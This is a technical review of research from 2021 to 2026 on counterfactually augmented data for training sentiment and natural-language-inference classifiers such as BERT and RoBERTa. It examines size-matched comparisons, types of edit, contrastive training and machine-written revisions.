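Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, controlled for dataset size by replacing some originals with revisions. For sentiment, they trained models on the 2019 reviews, using either originals alone or a set of the same size that was half revisions. They tested both kinds of model on 2,104 tweets from another dataset, 1,103 of them positive.

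The results are macro F1 scores averaged over five runs. Macro F1 averages a score for positive examples and a score for negative ones, so both labels count equally. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Film reviews: ordinary | Film reviews: augmented | Tweets: ordinary | Tweets: augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

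When trained on augmented data, both models did better on tweets and worse on film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple method that here used word frequencies, gained 0.16 on tweets, while BERT gained 0.02. Both improvements were statistically significant, but BERT's gain on tweets was smaller than its loss on film reviews.

The logistic regression scores also show why label balance matters. Sen and colleagues report the score for positive tweets separately, so the score for negative tweets can be calculated. Augmented data raised the positive score from 0.71 to 0.77 and the negative score from about 0.45 to 0.71. Most of the improvement was on negative tweets, so a test set with few of them would have shown a much smaller gain in accuracy. Augmentation can therefore affect the two labels very differently, although this doesn't prove that label balance caused the changes in the earlier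 Amazon and Yelp results.

Sen and colleagues also found that the augmented logistic regression model gave more of its largest weights to emotional words, while the ordinary model gave large weights to film words such as "script". This fits the idea that revisions direct a model towards words that keep their meaning outside film reviews. They put their BERT results in an appendix because they could not be sure that the available methods for measuring word importance were reliable for BERT.

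### A replication with RoBERTa

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a study of machine-written revisions, includes a size-matched comparison with RoBERTa-base. The training data were single sentences from the 2019 reviews instead of whole reviews. One training set had 8,173 original sentences, and the other had the same number, including 2,203 from the human revisions. The table gives average accuracy over 30 runs.

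| Test | Originals only | With human revisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.2 | 93.1 | −0.1 |
| Crowd revisions | 92.1 | 96.1 | +4.0 |
| Expert revisions | 86.9 | 92.8 | +6.0 |
| Amazon | 90.4 | 91.9 | +1.5 |
| Twitter | 77.9 | 80.3 | +2.4 |
| Yelp | 94.7 | 94.5 | −0.2 |

The 30 runs make it possible to estimate how much of each difference comes from randomness in training. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

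$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{30}}$$

For Twitter, the standard deviations are 1.72 and 1.60, which gives a standard error of 0.43 and a 95% margin of about 0.8 points. The margins for Amazon and Yelp are about 0.5 and 0.4. The gains on Amazon and Twitter are therefore larger than training randomness would normally produce, but the difference on Yelp is not. These margins don't include uncertainty from the choice of test examples or training revisions.

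The ordinary set was also a weaker baseline than the one in the 2019 study. Its 8,173 sentences came from the same pool of reviews that the editors had revised, whereas Kaushik and colleagues compared revisions with additional, independently written reviews. The same number of sentences drawn from more reviews would have covered more films and writers, and might have reduced or removed the advantage of the revisions.

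Howard and colleagues also tested adding 8,506 revised sentences to the full original training set, which doubled its size. Accuracy was 1.0 point higher on Twitter and 0.1 higher on Amazon than with the smaller augmented set, but 0.6 lower on Yelp. Most of the benefit had already come from the first 2,203 revised sentences.

RoBERTa's gain on Amazon is less than half of the 3.3 points that BERT gained in the follow-up by Kaushik and colleagues, but RoBERTa also made fewer errors to begin with. In both experiments, the revisions removed about 16% of the errors that the model made when trained on ordinary data. On Yelp, the revisions lowered BERT's error rate from 15.7% to 13.4% but did not reduce RoBERTa's, which was only 5.3% without them.

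## Dataset size, model and type of edit: the 2021 to 2022 analysis

Joshi and He tried to explain why experiments with CAD had given such different results. They compared augmented and ordinary training sets of equal size, and found that augmented NLI data helped on MNLI only when the sets were small. With larger sets, RoBERTa did better on ordinary data. Their explanation is that a model trained on revisions learns the features editors change and ignores the valid features they leave alone. The study first appeared in 2021, and the final version appeared at the ACL conference in May 2022.

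The analysis used the NLI revisions from the 2019 study and the edited BoolQ questions from Khashabi and colleagues. Every experiment used RoBERTa, and one also used BERT.

### A crossover at about 2,000 examples

In the main experiment on size, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on increasing amounts of augmented SNLI data, up to about 5,000 examples, and on ordinary SNLI samples of the same sizes. Below about 2,000 examples, the augmented data gave higher accuracy on MNLI. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off with augmented data but kept rising with ordinary data and became higher.

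Two teams could therefore use the same revisions, each match the sizes of the training sets it compares, and still reach opposite conclusions because they chose different sizes. Joshi and He found that revisions helped in an experiment with 1,400 examples (700 seeds and 700 revisions), while Huang and colleagues used 8,300 examples and found no advantage.

The crossover doesn't explain every disagreement about CAD. For example, the better NLI results in the 2019 study came from the same 8,330 augmented pairs, tested on held-out revisions instead of MNLI. The figure of 2,000 applies only to these sentence pairs. Film reviews are much longer than photo captions, and the augmented reviews were still ahead at 3,400 examples in the 2019 study. Howard and colleagues found gains for RoBERTa on Amazon reviews and tweets with 8,173 single sentences.

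The BoolQ curve is less favourable to the edits. With about 1,000 training questions, augmented and ordinary data gave similar results on MultiRC. With larger training sets, the augmented data gave worse results than ordinary data, and adding more augmented data lowered the score. Joshi and He suspect that the model overfitted to a few kinds of edit. Khashabi and colleagues had also found a lower MultiRC score with their full edited dataset. But the two results are not independent, because Joshi and He followed them in using a subset of MultiRC, presumably the same 260 questions. That is too few to measure small differences reliably.

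### BERT and RoBERTa

Joshi and He also compared two models on MNLI. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary SNLI | Augmented SNLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.74 (0.29) | 60.18 (1.05) | +0.4 |
| RoBERTa | 73.77 (1.16) | 70.05 (1.15) | −3.7 |

The standard deviations imply a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points on BERT's difference and 1.7 on RoBERTa's. BERT's result is therefore a tie, while RoBERTa's deficit is larger than randomness in training would normally produce.

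For an explanation, Joshi and He turned to earlier work by Tu, Lalwani and colleagues. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* found that pretrained models resist shortcuts mainly by learning from the few training examples that contradict them. When such examples are very scarce, pretrained models do as badly as models trained from scratch. *Guarding Against Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Understanding* (wing.nus, 2021), a set of slides covering both studies, gives the example of MNLI, which has only 727 training pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without being entailed by it. After training on MNLI, BERT-base scored 62.5% and RoBERTa-base 74.1% on a test of whether models mistake this overlap for entailment.

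If RoBERTa can learn more from a handful of helpful examples in ordinary data, revisions should help it less. This is plausible, but Joshi and He did not test it by counting or removing such examples in their own training sets.

The size of RoBERTa's loss is also somewhat uncertain. Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa too, and found similar accuracy with the two kinds of data. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that augmented data generally did better than the same amount of ordinary data. The only exception was a Bi-LSTM on NLI, so RoBERTa must have gained.

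With augmented data, their RoBERTa scored 71.0% on MNLI, close to the 70.05% in the table, so the disagreement is mostly about how well RoBERTa does with ordinary data. Fan and colleagues give this comparison only as a graph, and they chose each model's best checkpoint by its results on the training set, an unusual method. Together, the three studies give stronger evidence that RoBERTa gains nothing on MNLI than that it loses nearly four points.

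The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of data. Even with augmented data, RoBERTa scored about ten points higher than BERT did with either dataset.

### A valid feature that editors never change

The slides posted by wing.nus illustrate the proposed explanation with four short reviews. The seeds are a positive review, "The book is good", and a negative one, "The movie is boring". One editor changes the first to "The book is not good", and another changes the second to "The movie is fascinating". In the table below, a word's weight is the share of positive sentences that contain it minus the share of negative sentences that do.

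| Training sentences | book | movie | good | boring | fascinating | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeds and revisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The revisions correctly remove the weights on "book" and "movie". They also remove the weight on "good", because the editor reversed the sentence's meaning without changing that word, so "good", like "book", now appears once under each label. If the editor had written "The book is bad" instead, "good" would have kept a positive weight.

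Joshi and He make the same argument with a linear model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and three groups of features: valid features that editors change, valid features that they leave alone, and spurious features. The average value of every feature depends on the label, and individual examples vary randomly around that average. Editing moves the first group to the values typical of the opposite label. A regression trained on seeds and revisions then gives the spurious features no weight, as intended, but it also gives no weight to the unedited valid features, because they too stay the same when the label flips.

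Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much valid information the editors leave unchanged. Suppose the noise in each feature has a variance of 1. Measure the strength of a group by the squared length of its vector of average values, and let the two valid groups have a total strength of 1. If the unedited valid features have strength *u* and the spurious ones have strength *s*, the models' errors are:

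$$E_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{s}{2(2+s)}, \qquad E_{\text{augmented}} = \frac{u}{2(2-u)}$$

Error here is the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model that uses all the valid features and no spurious ones. Augmentation does more harm than good when:

$$u > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

If the spurious features are as strong as the valid ones, *s* is 1 and the break-even point is 0.5, so the augmented model is worse whenever editors leave more than half of the valid signal unchanged. If the spurious features are weaker, with *s* = 0.25 for example, the augmented model is worse whenever editors leave more than a fifth of it unchanged.

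Joshi and He state a stricter condition, that *u* must be greater than *s*, which is enough to make the augmented model worse but isn't the break-even point. Their proof also sets the total variance of each feature to 1, instead of the variance of the noise. The valid features would then predict the label perfectly, and the ordinary model would have no error. Fan and colleagues use a different measure, the angle between each classifier and the ideal one. With the same strengths and noise, their formula gives the same break-even condition as the calculation above.

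The linear model describes an extreme case in which editors never change certain features. In the pizza example from the same paper, the editor changed "eating" and left "two" alone, but other editors sometimes changed numbers, so a real model would probably give numbers too little weight rather than none.

### Six types of edit

To test the explanation on real data, Joshi and He needed a way to tell which features an editor had changed. They sorted the edits into types using categories from *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a program that generates counterfactual text. The last column gives each type's share of the 6,896 NLI examples they classified, counting both seeds and revisions.

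| Type | What the editor does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement ("resemantic") | Replaces a short phrase and keeps the sentence structure | 40% |
| Word replacement ("lexical") | Replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" with "running" | 23% |
| Insertion | Only adds words, such as "tall" before "man" | 21% |
| Deletion | Only removes words | 8% |
| Quantifier | Changes a number or quantity, such as "many" to "three" | 5% |
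| Negation | Adds or removes a negation such as "not" | 3% |

*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists all eight *Polyjuice* types of edit. Joshi and He left out two of them, restructuring a sentence and shuffling its key phrases.

Only the three most common types of edit had enough examples for training. For each, the researchers trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 revisions of that type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each test set also contains seeds and revisions of a single type. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, with bold marking tests on the type of edit used in training.

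| Training data | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacement | **79.7** | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | **79.3** | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacement | 77.1 | 76.4 | **75.3** | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The results for the model trained on insertions fit the explanation best. It did 4.4 points better than the ordinary model on insertions and 7.3 points worse on word replacements. The models trained on revisions did worse than the ordinary model in 11 of the 15 tests on types of edit they had not seen. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, perhaps because phrase replacement is a broad category that covers many of the same changes as the others.

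However, the ordinary scores come from one random sample of SNLI, which seems to have been a lucky one. When Joshi and He average over five samples in an appendix, the ordinary scores fall on every test, by only 0.1 points on word replacements but by 5.2 on quantifiers. The same appendix lists different scores for the models trained on revisions, most of them higher, without explaining the change. For example, the insertion model scores 71.1% on word replacements instead of 67.8%.

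With the appendix scores and the five-sample average, the models trained on revisions do worse than the ordinary model in only 4 of the 15 tests on unseen types of edit, and all four involve the model trained on insertions. The largest gap is on negation, where the test set has 80 examples and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. There is still reasonable evidence that training on insertions alone can hurt, but not that training on a single type of edit hurts whatever the type.

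One possible reason is that adding a detail to a hypothesis often makes it neutral, as when "the man" becomes "the tall man". Training only on such edits gives a model few examples of words that contradict each other. The researchers chose each model by its accuracy on the type of edit it had trained on, which may also have widened the gaps.

The harm also nearly disappeared when revisions were a small part of a larger training set. Joshi and He trained on 7,000 SNLI pairs, of which 700 were revisions of one type. The model trained with insertions then scored 80.4% on word replacements, against 79.9% for 7,000 ordinary pairs. On a test that combined all the types, the three sets with revisions scored between 72.9% and 73.4%, against 71.4% for ordinary data. These tests consist of seeds and revisions of seeds, so they don't measure how the mixture would do on MNLI. The results suggest that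 the damage in the smaller sets came from relying heavily on one type of edit, and that ordinary examples can counteract it.

The BoolQ results give the explanation less support. In early trials, models trained on the edited data alone did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He kept the original training set of 9,427 questions and replaced 683 of them with edits of one type. The three resulting models beat the ordinary one in 10 of 12 tests on types of edit they had not seen. For instance, the model trained with word replacements scored 70.8% on changed quantities, compared with 61.0% for the model trained on ordinary data. Some of this gain may come from shared editing habits and from the original workers' attempts to fool a model trained on BoolQ. Even so, editing one feature did not generally stop these models from using others.

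### More types at the same size

Joshi and He next tested whether a wider range of edits helps on MNLI. Keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, they started with 700 seeds and 700 insertions, then added word replacements, phrase replacements and finally the remaining types. Accuracy rose with the number of edit types, and the set with all six did better than an ordinary sample of the same size.

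This is the study's best evidence that the content of the edits matters. Every training set had the same number of seeds and revisions, so the improvement can't come from more data or fewer near-duplicates.

But the researchers started with insertions, the type that transferred worst in their other experiment. Each later step replaced some insertions with edits that may have been better for training. If so, a set containing only phrase replacements might have done as well as the mixture. Repeating the experiment with different starting types would separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of fewer insertions.

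### Negation and shared wording

Huang and colleagues had guessed that the revisions strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. Joshi and He measured this by counting the labels of all hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't". They did the same for hypotheses in which more than 90% of the words also appear in the premise. The slides posted by wing.nus give the percentages.

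| Hypotheses | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With negation, seeds | 19 | 29 | 52 |
| With negation, augmented data | 19 | 14 | 66 |
| High word overlap, seeds | 66 | 15 | 19 |
| High word overlap, augmented data | 77 | 13 | 10 |

Both shortcuts became more reliable in the augmented data. Among hypotheses with negation, the share labeled contradiction rose from 52% to 66%, and almost all of that increase came from a drop in the neutral share. Under the assumptions of the earlier estimate for these revisions, 66% would mean that workers used negation in roughly one in eight of the contradictory hypotheses they wrote, about four times the rate in SNLI. Few of the edits are negation edits, but negation words are so rare in the seeds that even a few additions can change the label proportions.

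Models trained on the augmented data also did worse on two tests of the negation shortcut.

| Test | Ordinary SNLI | Augmented data of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis | 57.5 | 49.6 |
| MNLI pairs with negation that are not contradictions | 63.3 | 55.7 |

The second test uses ordinary sentences, whereas the evidence from Huang and colleagues came only from the artificial phrase. The loss is about the same, at 7.6 points compared with 7.9. Both losses are larger than the variation between runs would normally produce.

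Some of this loss may have causes other than negation. RoBERTa trained on augmented data also scored 3.7 points lower on MNLI as a whole, so perhaps half of the loss on these pairs comes from the model being weaker in general. The second test also leaves out contradictions, so any model less inclined to predict contradiction will do better on it. Comparing scores on MNLI contradictions with and without negation words would help distinguish these possibilities.

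Nor can negation explain much of the null result on MNLI. Entailments containing a negation word make up under 1% of the MNLI training pairs counted earlier. Suppose that negated entailments and negated neutral pairs together made up as much as 5% of the test. Losing 7.6 points on them would lower overall accuracy by only:

$$0.05 \times 7.6 \approx 0.4 \text{ points}$$

The strengthened shortcut matters to someone whose text contains many negations, but it is too small to account for a 3.7-point loss.

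The researchers showed that word overlap changed in the data, but they did not show that the models changed as a result. Their models scored below 10% on the non-entailment half of HANS with either kind of training data, so the test could not detect any additional harm.

### How much of the null result this explains

The learning curve shows that Huang and colleagues got their null result at a dataset size where the benefit of the revisions had already disappeared, but it doesn't show why the benefit disappears. Joshi and He suggest that enlarging an augmented set adds new types of edit more slowly than enlarging an ordinary set adds new valid features.

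The six edit categories are too coarse to test this. Even negation, the rarest type, would supply about 40 of 1,400 randomly chosen examples, so a small set already contains every type and the number of types cannot rise as the set grows. The theory is about features, and a single type can involve hundreds of them. Replacing "swimming" with "running" and "red" with "blue" are both word replacements, but they teach a model different things. A closer test would count the distinct words or meanings that editors changed at each dataset size.

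Repetition could also explain the plateau, since augmented sets have fewer independent scenes and less varied wording than ordinary sets of the same size. This might matter less in a small training set, where knowing which words determine the label is valuable, than in a large one. The experiment with increasing numbers of types suggests that coverage has some effect when repetition is held constant. But it used only 1,400 examples, so it can't show whether coverage or repetition causes the plateau above 2,000.

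Limited coverage could also explain why revisions have worked better for sentiment than for NLI. Fan and colleagues argue that sentiment depends on relatively few valid features, so editors change most of them, while NLI depends on many more. The 2019 reviews fit this in one respect, because two editors of the same review mostly changed different words. If one editor left an opinion word alone, another would often change it in a different review.

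Their own sentiment results suggest that the edits may still not prepare a model for complicated sentences. Adding the human revisions to the seeds raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 91.5% to 94.3% on Amazon reviews but lowered it from 86.4% to 85.5% on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. Fan and colleagues examined the SST-2 errors and found that the augmented model often failed on sentences with a complicated structure. In one example, the reviewer called a film predictable but praised its style and depth. The model trained on original data predicted positive with 99% confidence, while the augmented model narrowly predicted negative.

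Minimal edits usually change words but not sentence structure, so the theory predicts this kind of mistake. But the researchers picked out five such sentences as illustrations, and the drop on SST-2 is under one point. Neither they nor Joshi and He measured how much of the valid information editors change in each task, an amount that would have to differ between reviews and sentence pairs.

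## Pair-aware training and machine-written revisions, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have tried to improve the results of training on CAD in two ways. Some kept the human revisions and changed the training objective so that a model learns from each original and its revision as a pair. Others had language models write the revisions. Most of these studies report gains, but often over a baseline trained on fewer examples. *PairCFR* (2024) has the most complete size-matched comparison. Plain training on human revisions gave RoBERTa no gain on MNLI and a small average gain for sentiment. A pair-aware objective did better, but training RoBERTa on ordinary data with a similar objective produced much of the same improvement.

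### Penalties for treating a pair differently

Fan and colleagues accepted Joshi and He's explanation that models trained on revisions ignore valid features that editors leave unchanged. They called this myopia and added two penalties to the usual training loss to counter it.

The first penalty treats originals and revisions as two environments and discourages the model from relying on features whose link to the label differs between them. The link between "horror" and sentiment reverses in the revisions, so the penalty should lower the word's weight. But the same applies to valid words that editors leave alone, such as "good" in "The book is not good". The penalty seems unable to restore the weight on "good" without also restoring it on "horror".

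The mathematical argument that Fan and colleagues give for the penalty has the same limitation. In their linear model, a classifier trained on ordinary data has weights Φₑ on edited features, Φᵤ on unedited valid features and Φᵣ on spurious ones. A classifier trained on augmented data keeps only Φₑ. Mixing the two in proportions λ and 1 − λ gives:

$$\lambda(\Phi_e, \Phi_u, \Phi_r) + (1-\lambda)(\Phi_e, 0, 0) = (\Phi_e,\ \lambda\Phi_u,\ \lambda\Phi_r)$$

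The mixture is closest to the ideal classifier when:

$$\lambda = \frac{|\Phi_u|^2}{|\Phi_u|^2 + |\Phi_r|^2}$$

If the unedited and spurious features are equally strong, λ is one half, and the mixture recovers half of each. That is a reasonable compromise, but adding ordinary examples to the augmented set could probably achieve something similar.

The second penalty compares the model's internal representations of an original and its revision. Each representation is a list of numbers, and only part of it affects the predicted label. The penalty is the squared distance between the remaining parts, which trains the model to represent the two texts alike except in the part that affects the label.

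The table shows average accuracy on Amazon, Yelp and SST-2 for sentiment, and on the two halves of MNLI for NLI.

| Training | BERT, sentiment | RoBERTa, sentiment | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds alone | 85.4 | 90.3 | 54.3 | 67.9 |
| Seeds and human revisions | 88.4 | 91.6 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| The same data with both penalties | 90.1 | 93.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

The last two rows use the same data, so dataset size can't explain the 1.2 to 1.7 points gained from the penalties. The larger gains over the seeds were measured after adding data, unlike the size-matched results from the same paper discussed earlier.

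The researchers report gains of 1.0 to 5.9 points, and both ends of that range come from sentiment models trained on machine-written revisions. The 5.9-point gain is for RoBERTa, which averaged 81.6% with those revisions and 87.5% after the researchers added the penalties. It had scored 90.3% with the human-written seeds alone, so the penalties reversed only part of the drop that the revisions had caused.

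### Contrastive training on pairs

*PairCFR* combines the usual classification loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with different labels. It also puts each original in the same training batch as its revisions, so the model always has to separate them.

For a text *i*, another text *p* with the same label, and texts *n* with different labels, the contrastive loss is:

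$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s_{in}/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the similarity of two representations, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar texts. Only the edited words distinguish an original from its own revision, but the model can use any difference to separate the original from an unrelated text, which should encourage it to use features that the editors left alone.

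The balance between these two effects depends on the temperature and batch size. Suppose a review has a similarity of 0.7 to its own revision and 0.1 to an unrelated review with the opposite label. At the temperature of 0.3 that the researchers used for sentiment, the loss pushes the revision away e², or about 7.4, times as hard as the unrelated review, so the batch would need seven or eight such reviews to match the push on the revision. This may be why accuracy first rose with larger batches. It then levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because the unrelated texts began to outweigh the revisions.

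The researchers compared their method with several others, giving every method the same number of training examples. They averaged ten runs for sentiment and seven for NLI. In the table below, the sentiment scores are averages over Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and SST-2, and the MNLI scores are averages over its two halves. The third column of scores shows the better of two methods that use a contrastive loss without revisions.

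| Model and test | Ordinary data | Augmented data | Ordinary data, contrastive loss | Augmented data, PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 58.4 | 59.7 | 58.2 | 61.4 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 70.8 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| BERT, sentiment | 85.4 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 87.1 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 89.9 |

The first two columns of scores replicate the earlier size-matched experiments on the same revisions. For NLI, RoBERTa gained nothing on MNLI, which matches the result from Huang and colleagues but not the 3.7-point loss that Joshi and He found. BERT gained 1.3 points, which is close to the margin of error for seven runs.

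For sentiment, augmented data produced small gains on average but a consistent loss on Yelp. The table shows how many points higher each model scored with augmented data than with ordinary data. SBERT is a version of BERT designed for comparing sentences.

| Model | Amazon | Yelp | Twitter | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0 | −1.1 | +1.6 | +3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +1.4 | −1.8 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| SBERT | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.0 | +0.8 |

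All three losses on Yelp are larger than randomness in training would normally produce. Kaushik and colleagues had found that revisions improved BERT's accuracy on Yelp, but their model scored only 84.3% with ordinary data, compared with 91.0% in *PairCFR*. The two teams may have used different Yelp reviews, but better-tuned training could also explain much of the difference. A BERT model that already classifies nine in ten reviews correctly may have less to gain from revisions, like RoBERTa in the experiment by Howard and colleagues.

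Plain training on augmented data lowered accuracy on the negation stress test by 5.5 points for BERT, 6.7 for RoBERTa and 10.2 for SBERT, compared with training on an equal amount of ordinary data. Three teams have now found that the NLI revisions make models worse on this test. Putting each original and its revisions in the same batch, without changing the loss, raised RoBERTa's score from 45.8% to 54.4%, but raised the other models' scores by less than a point.

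### How much of the gain needs revisions?

PairCFR beat plain training on ordinary data in all four rows of the first table. That comparison changes both the data and the training objective, so it doesn't show how much the revisions contributed. The contrastive methods without revisions help separate the two effects.

For RoBERTa, the revisions seem to have contributed little. On sentiment, PairCFR gained 2.7 points over plain training on ordinary data, and training without revisions could gain 2.4. On MNLI, PairCFR gained 1.2 points, and a contrastive loss on ordinary data gained 0.7. The revisions mattered more for BERT. On MNLI, neither contrastive method improved on plain training when used without revisions, while PairCFR gained 3 points.

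Like the experiment suggested earlier, one of those methods uses rewrites that keep the original label. It paraphrases sentences by translating them into another language and back, then applies a contrastive loss. On MNLI, it scored 58.2% with BERT and 71.5% with RoBERTa, compared with 61.4% and 72.0% for PairCFR. This is some evidence that changing the label helps BERT, but the comparison is far from controlled, because the two methods also differ in their contrastive losses, in who or what rewrote the text, and probably in how many independent originals they used.

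*PairCFR* also reran the method from Fan and colleagues. With RoBERTa, it averaged 70.8% on MNLI, the same as plain training on ordinary data. Fan and colleagues had reported 72.7% for it. The reported advantage of these penalties over ordinary data may therefore depend on training details that the rerun didn't reproduce.

Another experiment in *PairCFR* used T5, a pretrained model that can also generate text, and increased the number of revisions per seed from one to four. Accuracy on the first half of MNLI rose from 65.2% to 71.0%. The researchers credit the greater variety of edits, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, so this comparison does not control for dataset size.

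They also report that training on 8,300 augmented pairs beat training on 20,000 original ones by an average of 3.3 points across five out-of-domain tests. Almost all of that lead comes from the word-overlap stress test, where the augmented set scored 67.1% and the original set 52.9%. On the two halves of MNLI, the augmented set led by 1.5 and 0.2 points. Matching 20,000 original pairs on MNLI with fewer than half as many examples is still a good result, although the revisions, unlike the original pairs, cost money.

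### Machine-written revisions at a fixed size

Language models make revisions much cheaper and remove the need to keep edits small. Howard and colleagues extracted the concepts in a sentence from a film review, such as "movie" or "plot devices", and had GPT-2, an early text generator, write a new sentence containing them. One version of GPT-2 was trained further on positive sentences and another on negative ones, and the researchers used the version with the opposite sentiment to the original sentence. One set of revisions kept only the first word of the original, and another kept its longest neutral opening.

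The size-matched comparison covers the human revisions discussed earlier, these two sets, and two older automatic methods that change individual words. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy with the same sizes as before (8,173 sentences, including 2,203 revisions).

| Source of revisions | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Key words removed or replaced | 77.0 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
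| Key words replaced with antonyms | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| GPT-2, from the first word | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
| GPT-2, from the neutral opening | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Crowdworkers | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

On Amazon, the GPT-2 revisions helped as much as the human ones. On Twitter they helped less than half as much, and on Yelp no source of revisions gave a clear gain. The older methods did worse, and removing or replacing key words lowered accuracy on Yelp by 1.5 points.

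When Howard and colleagues added all the GPT-2 revisions to the full set of originals instead, they got similar results. The neutral-opening revisions brought the training set to 12,905 sentences. Compared with the size-matched set, accuracy was 0.4 points higher on Amazon, 0.1 higher on Twitter and 0.3 lower on Yelp. As with the human revisions, the first couple of thousand GPT-2 revisions gave most of the benefit.

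Equal size is a weaker control for machine-written revisions than for human ones, because the generator adds information from its own training. The two versions of GPT-2 had learned to write positive and negative text from SST-2, a separate set of labelled film-review sentences. Models trained on their output therefore benefited indirectly from labels that the ordinary baseline lacked. A fairer baseline would include some SST-2 sentences among its 8,173 training examples.

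Some of the revisions also had wrong or doubtful labels. When the researchers checked a sample of 50, only about half of the neutral-opening revisions had changed the sentiment. If that rate is typical, about 1,100 of the 8,173 training sentences had such labels. Accuracy on Amazon still rose as much as it did with human revisions. The gain is therefore less likely to have come only from contrasting two versions of a sentence with opposite labels, and new wording may have helped too.

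Some resemblance to the original still seemed to matter. Howard and colleagues also had GPT-2 write sentences of the opposite sentiment without the required concepts, and these worked less well on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. But the unconstrained sentences were also more repetitive, which could explain part of the difference.

### Adding more and more revisions

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, used one model to find the words that most influenced a classification and another to replace them with text that fits a different label. They trained a classifier based on T5-small on about 22,500 original IMDb reviews, then added revisions in increasing amounts, so every comparison also enlarged the training set.

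| Revisions added, as a share of the originals | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| 8%, human | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| 1%, machine-written | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| 2%, machine-written | 86.7 | 89.6 |
| 4%, machine-written | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| 8%, machine-written | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| 85%, machine-written | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| 100%, machine-written and unfiltered | 86.4 | 89.1 |

Treviso and colleagues read this as a sign that a few good revisions help and a large number hurts, as Huang and colleagues and Joshi and He had suggested. The pattern is not very clear, because the gain at 4% had already vanished at 8%, and each score averages only five runs that typically varied by half a point to a point. With so many amounts tested, the best one will look good partly by luck.

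The recovery in the last row also has more than one possible cause. In the sets up to 85%, the researchers kept only revisions that a classifier assigned to the intended label. The last set adds back the rejected revisions, so accuracy rose after they added the examples most likely to have wrong labels. The filter may have removed difficult but useful examples, or the difference may be noise.

Another reason for caution is that Treviso and colleagues weighted errors on revisions by only 0.01 in their reported IMDb settings. Their appendix suggests that this weight also applied when they simply added revisions to the training data. If so, the 900 revisions in the 4% set counted for about as much as nine originals, so it would be surprising if they raised accuracy by a whole point.

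For NLI, they added revisions to the full SNLI training set. Accuracy on the first half of MNLI was 64.6% without revisions, 64.2% with human revisions, and between 64.4% and 64.5% with machine-written ones. They also tried a pair-aware objective, which encourages the classifier to pick out the replaced words in both versions of a text. Among the models trained with the full set of revisions, it gave the best average scores on Amazon and Yelp, but it gave no gain on MNLI. The human revisions are only 1% or 2% of the full SNLI set, so a large effect was unlikely. But adding revisions without removing other examples favours the revisions, and they still gave no benefit here.

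### Work from 2026

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, prompted three language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to write revisions in six languages. One of their tasks was XNLI, a version of MNLI with translations into other languages. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on up to 2,400 original pairs and, separately, on those pairs plus one revision of each. Adding the revisions doubles the dataset, so the comparison is additive.

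With English training data, accuracy on ordinary English XNLI pairs rose from 68.7% to between 69.9% and 71.7%, depending on which model wrote the revisions. Accuracy on the human SNLI revisions from the 2019 study fell from 38% to between 26% and 34%. This is surprising, because augmented data usually helps most on held-out revisions.

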